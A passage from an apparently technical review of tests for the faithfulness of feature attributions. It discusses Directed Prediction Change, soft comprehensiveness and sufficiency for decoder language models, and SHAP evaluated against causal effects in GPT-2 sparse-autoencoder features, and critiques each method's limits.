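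An ordinary deletion test can penalize correct local attributions. A positive gradient means that increasing the feature increases the output. If the baseline is higher than the feature's current value, "removing" the feature increases it, so the output should rise, but the test counts this rise as an error. Directed Prediction Change corrects this by multiplying each change in output by the signs of the attribution and of the change in the feature. On linear models, where the gradient is the correct local attribution, it scored little better than random numbers before the correction and better than all the other methods after it.

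The new test needed 40 model runs per image instead of the 640 that the authors used for infidelity. Its median running time on images of skin lesions was about a tenth as long. Whether it measures the same thing is less clear. The study compared 4,744 explanation settings on the skin images and on credit data, using a linear model and a neural network for each. For the methods other than LIME, the rank correlation between the two tests was between −0.42 and −0.71. Negative values mean agreement here, because low infidelity is good. For LIME, the results were mixed:

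| Model | Rank correlation for LIME settings |
|---|---|
| Credit data, linear | −0.83 |
| Credit data, neural network | 0.70 |
| Skin images, linear | −0.07 |
| Skin images, neural network | −0.64 |

Iselborn and colleagues blame the exceptions on infidelity, whose values lay very close together and contained outliers. They may be right, but comparing two tests can't show which one is wrong. They also call the new test trustworthy because it is deterministic, but repeating the same 40 runs also repeats any error that comes from looking at only one sequence of removals in each direction. The new test uses only the order and signs of the attributions, so it can't replace infidelity for checking their size.

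A separate problem with their use of infidelity is that they computed attributions for logits but evaluated them on probabilities. With two classes, a small change in the logit changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so plain squared error would penalise exact logit attributions for being too large. Rescaling the attributions would fix most of this for small changes.

### Removal tests on language models

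A removal test for text can remove words by setting their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the network, to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The soft sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. The soft comprehensiveness test instead removes each word with that probability.

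This creates a bias that Sensitivity-n avoids by fixing n. Suppose one method gives four words the scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3) and another gives them the squares of those scores, (0.81, 0.36, 0.36, 0.09). The first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second 1.62, so the first can look more sufficient just because more of the text is kept. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power makes the expected share of kept words equal a chosen value, then vary that value to obtain a curve.

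The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the two methods in this example identical. The corrected test therefore ignores some differences in size that a Sensitivity-n score would detect. It also requires scores between 0 and 1, so the scores cannot represent negative evidence.

Huang and Chan tested attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models, including their own gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM. Grad-ELLM did well on the corrected comprehensiveness test, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. They also distinguish two ways of running the model after removing a word. Letting the model recompute its attention weights, which control how information moves between words, measures the full effect of the removal. Freezing those weights at their original values isolates the loss of the word's content, so it gives a different removal effect for the same word.

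Other work removes features inside the network. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and computed attributions for the probe's output. Then they changed the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

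For 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP attributions and the size of the measured effects was 0.26 with a linear probe and 0.28 with a small neural network. When the signs were kept, the correlations were slightly negative and not statistically significant. On the neural probe, agreement between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they are faithful to causal effects.

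The conclusion is sound, but the low correlations don't show that the attributions misdescribe the probe. On a linear probe, the three methods give the same attributions, and these satisfy Sensitivity-n exactly at every n if removal uses the same baseline. The mismatch arises because the attributions explain the probe's output, while the effects were measured on a different output, GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The attributions are also averages over many sentences, and the main experiment added to the features instead of removing them. In a test that did set features to zero, sentence by sentence, the correlation for the linear probe was still only 0.20 among active features. Even a perfect Sensitivity-n score on a probe would therefore be weak evidence about the language model.
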